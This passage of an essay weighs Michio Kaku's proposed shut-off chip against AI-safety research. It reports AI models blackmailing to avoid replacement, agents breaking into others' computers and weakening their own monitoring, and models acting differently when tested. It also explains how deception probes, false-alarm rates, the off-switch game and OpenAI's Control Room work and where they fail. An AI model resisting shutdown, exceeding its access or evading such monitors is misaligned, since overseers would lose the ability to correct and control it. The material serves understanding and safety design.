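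Hinton goes much further. In *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, Landymore (2026) reports that Hinton said in October 2026 that AI is already conscious and has "just as much subjective experience as we do". Hinton cited a paper in which models changed their behaviour when they thought they were being tested. He argued that such a model is aware of the test, and that "being conscious and being aware are pretty much the same thing". He had already called AI models conscious in June, in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*.

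LeCun disagrees and dismisses talk of AI consciousness as an illusion, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿再抛悲观论* (2026), a Chinese report on Hinton's interview. Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, debated the question with Hinton on stage in Toronto. Frosst called language models "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree", according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*.

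Hinton moves too quickly from situational awareness to conscious awareness. A system that detects a test and acts on it has situational awareness. It may also have conscious experience, as a person would, but the behaviour alone cannot establish that, especially when the system was trained on human writing about being tested.

Kaku does not have to settle this dispute, but he has to say which kind of awareness he means, and either answer creates a problem for him. His own definition of self-awareness is the ability to place oneself in a model of the future that serves one's goal. An AI that reads about its replacement and uses blackmail to prevent it is doing something very close to that. On this definition, machines became partly self-aware by 2025. Self-awareness might still be what makes them dangerous, but Kaku's date, the end of the century, would be about 75 years too late, and his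 advice not to worry yet would be wrong.

Kaku could reply that the models only imitate a being with a future, but that is hard to reconcile with his own remark that a robot's talk about redness would one day make it irrelevant whether the robot really understood redness. If performance is enough there, he cannot easily require more than performance when a model makes plans. He could also reply that the models' picture of the world is too incomplete. This reply has some force, because the definition he gave Nautilus also covers space, and models still make elementary mistakes about space.

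If self-awareness instead means having experiences, machines may not be self-aware in 2100 or ever, and his date might hold. But the danger would no longer depend on self-awareness. The Medicare breach would have been the same whether or not the agent felt anything, and the coffee robot's calculation doesn't include experience.

Kaku is right that a machine's knowledge of itself matters for safety. A model that can tell when people are watching can behave well during tests and differently afterwards, which makes a bad goal harder to find. Unlike the program that ran past the coin, a model with the same kind of flaw and a good understanding of its situation might be able to hide its mistake.

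## Would a shut-off chip work?

Kaku has told Big Think and others that his chip should shut a robot off if the robot has murderous thoughts, but he has never explained how the chip would work. The basic idea is much older. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote the talk in *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical study of whether a robot would let people turn it off.

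Kaku compared the chip to Asimov's Three Laws, but the two work differently. Under the laws, a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. Asimov's robots apply these laws whenever they make a decision. Kaku's chip stops the robot from outside its decision-making, which helps if the robot has the wrong goals. An Asimov robot might refuse an order to shut down, because the first law outranks obedience and the robot might conclude that someone would come to harm without it.

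The chip would need a detector that recognises the murderous thought and a switch that then stops the robot.

### Detecting murderous thoughts

A machine can do harm without having murderous thoughts, so a detector that looked for hatred or a wish to kill would probably miss Kaku's runaway drone, the Claude model that brought a toddler a knife in simulations, and the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

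Deception is more useful to look for, because a system that works against its operators will often have to hide what it is doing. Developers can look for it in the reasoning that many models write out before they act, or in a model's internal activity, the millions of numbers it computes to produce each word. OpenAI monitors both, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Its classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, check a model's internal state for anything suspicious. They are probably the closest thing in use to the detector in Kaku's chip.

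The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's internal activity as a list of numbers while it gives answers that they have labelled as honest or deceptive. They find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. A sum above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. A probe can detect a lie that the model's written reasoning does not reveal, but it depends on the examples used to train it. If the researchers told the model to lie in every deceptive example, the probe may have learned to recognise a model following that instruction, and it could miss a model that deceives people without being told to.

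Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if harmful episodes are rare. Suppose one episode in a million is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful episodes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million episodes, it would very probably catch the harmful one but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. If one episode in a thousand were harmful, the detector would raise only about ten false alarms for each harmful episode.

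Kaku's chip would act on every alarm by itself. If an episode were an hour of work, a household robot with this detector would shut down needlessly about once every 100 hours. Its owner might put up with that, but a self-driving car that did the same on a motorway would be dangerous. The maker could raise the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more real cases.

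OpenAI's classifiers pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can alert staff, as The Next Web reports. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, the company pauses flagged activity unless a review shows within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If a second check cleared 99% of the false alarms in the example above, about 100 would remain for each real case, and a third check as good as the second would leave about one. But this works only if the checks make different mistakes, and each check may also clear a real case. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

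### The off-switch game

Even if the detector correctly raises an alarm, the switch still has to work. A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, as Russell's coffee robot did, so a capable one may try to stop people from using the switch. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it.

Nate Soares and colleagues studied how to build such a system in *Corrigibility* (2015). According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, they tried to adjust a robot's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to keep the switch working.

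Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, wanted a robot with a positive reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot has a plan and can do one of three things:

1. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch.
2. It can tell the human about the plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off.

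The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is. The human knows what the plan is worth, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information.

Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the human to decide, and the human never makes a mistake, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting is therefore the robot's best choice, even though it thinks its plan is probably good.

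If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, they will stop some good plans and let some bad ones through, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8. That is still better than acting at once. With these numbers, the robot should wait if the human is wrong less than a third of the time.

A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10, however, will bypass a human who would wrongly stop it one time in ten. It gets 10 by acting at once, but only 9 on average by waiting for the human.

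| What the robot believes | Acts at once | Waits for a faultless human | Waits for a human who errs 10% of the time | Switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +10, 20% chance of −20 | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The robot does not have to be certain to behave like this. With the same payoffs and the same human, it does better by bypassing the human once it is more than about 95% sure the plan is good.

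Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the robot's incentive to wait as a general formula:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is what the plan is worth to the human, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of that worth go ahead. E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. With the human who errs 10% of the time, Δ is 6.8 − 4 = 2.8 for the uncertain robot and 9 − 10 = −1 for the certain one. They proved that if the human always chooses correctly, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

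So a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its switch alone if it can learn something from their decision to use it. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, the robot would get only 2 by waiting and would do better to act at once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the result to a human who communicates preferences imperfectly. The robot still leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and the paper warns against building AI on methods that ignore uncertainty.

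A machine can be right to overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. A robot made as uncertain as possible would also be of little use, so designers face the difficult task of giving it as much uncertainty as the facts justify.

The game is also heavily simplified, with only one human, one robot and one decision. The flat 10% error rate in the example above is another simplification, since the imperfect human in the 2016 paper makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. A bigger limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's use of the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants from that source, and then decide for itself.

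But the game's most important assumption for Kaku's proposal is that the robot is already trying to do what is best for the human. The program that learned to run past the coin had no such aim, and its developers left it out by accident. A robot with a goal like that program's would gain nothing from a human's opinion of its plan. The game therefore shows what a cooperative machine should be like, but not how to control the kind Kaku worries about, which has goals of its own. A switch for that kind of machine has to work whether or not the machine cooperates.

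### OpenAI's stop system

Kaku imagined one chip in one robot's brain. A modern AI model is a file of numbers, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once, so the switch has to be in the computer system that runs them. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a switch of this kind that the company has built. The system, also called Control Room, tracks the jobs that use models across the company's research computers, including training and testing, and can stop any of them. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

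凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the system works. A separate model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on how serious the risk is. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. This can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

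Control Room also has a feature that Kaku's chip lacks, at least as he described it. If the system breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. The coffee robot had something to gain by disabling a simple off switch because it could then keep running, but a model that disabled Control Room would stop itself. This removes much of the incentive to attack the switch, whatever the model's intentions.

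A shut-off chip does not remove a model's incentive to avoid detection. The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop the job, and by then the model may have been misbehaving for much longer. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, and a switch is no use if nobody knows to press it. People can also fail to act on a warning. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) lists an alert that did not lead to the expected shutdown among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

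The system's reach is limited too. It covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, while the company's public services have their own shutdown arrangements, according to 凤凰网. But the system could not stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers, or undo what a model had already done over the internet. This is one reason to keep models offline during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, describes containing models in closed environments during research. Models are trained without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

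### When people need a fail-safe

Kaku deserves credit for telling a large audience in 2010 that people would need a way to shut AI down, when many still assumed that a machine would never resist or that unplugging it would be easy. The main parts of his proposal, a monitor that examines a machine's thoughts and a switch that acts on the result, are recognisable in what OpenAI has built.

Kaku was wrong about when a fail-safe would become necessary. Eight years after he said people would not need one for decades, OpenAI built Control Room to deal with problems it already had. His example of a runaway drone also counts against waiting, since such a drone would need an off switch whether or not it was self-aware.

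Waiting would be risky even if the danger were as far away as Kaku thinks. Engineers find the faults in a safety system by using it, which is safer while the machines are still too weak to exploit those faults. If the off-switch game is a good guide, developers also need to learn how to train systems to be suitably unsure of what people want. They cannot use a chip to add this uncertainty after a system has learned its goals.

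### Merging with machines

Kaku never claimed that the chip would work forever, and he proposed that humans merge with the machines once it failed. In the Reddit answer that Rivers reported, he added that people in the far future would have to decide for themselves how much to alter their bodies and minds.

He did not say on Reddit what merging would involve, but he had described an early form of it in a 2014 interview with the website Biographile. He said that chips connected to the brains of paralysed people already let them move mechanical arms, write emails and surf the web, and he expected the technology to become widely available. Merging more fully is attractive because people would share the machines' abilities and would no longer have to control a more intelligent rival.

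Merging with machines could work only if it happened before they learned to evade their fail-safes. Kaku allowed centuries for this, but only because he expected AI to improve slowly. Software can improve within months, while brain implants need surgery and long medical trials. If AI becomes hard to control in the next few decades, merging will probably not be available to most people in time.

Merging with machines would also leave the problem of goals unsolved. Someone who connected their brain to a machine with a misaligned goal would give it a new way to influence them. The connection would be safe only if the machine already served that person's interests, and then they would not need to merge with it for protection. Some people would presumably refuse to merge, and machines with no human part would still exist. Those machines might have an advantage, because a human brain would not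 slow them down.

Kaku knew that some researchers were working on the machines' goals directly. He told Biographile about "friendly AI", which he described as a branch of AI theory that analyses the programs needed to make robots acceptable to humans. He also said that robots would need to make value judgements, such as whom to save in an emergency. Work on the machines' goals would make us less likely to need a shut-off chip, and merging with the machines would be dangerous without such work.
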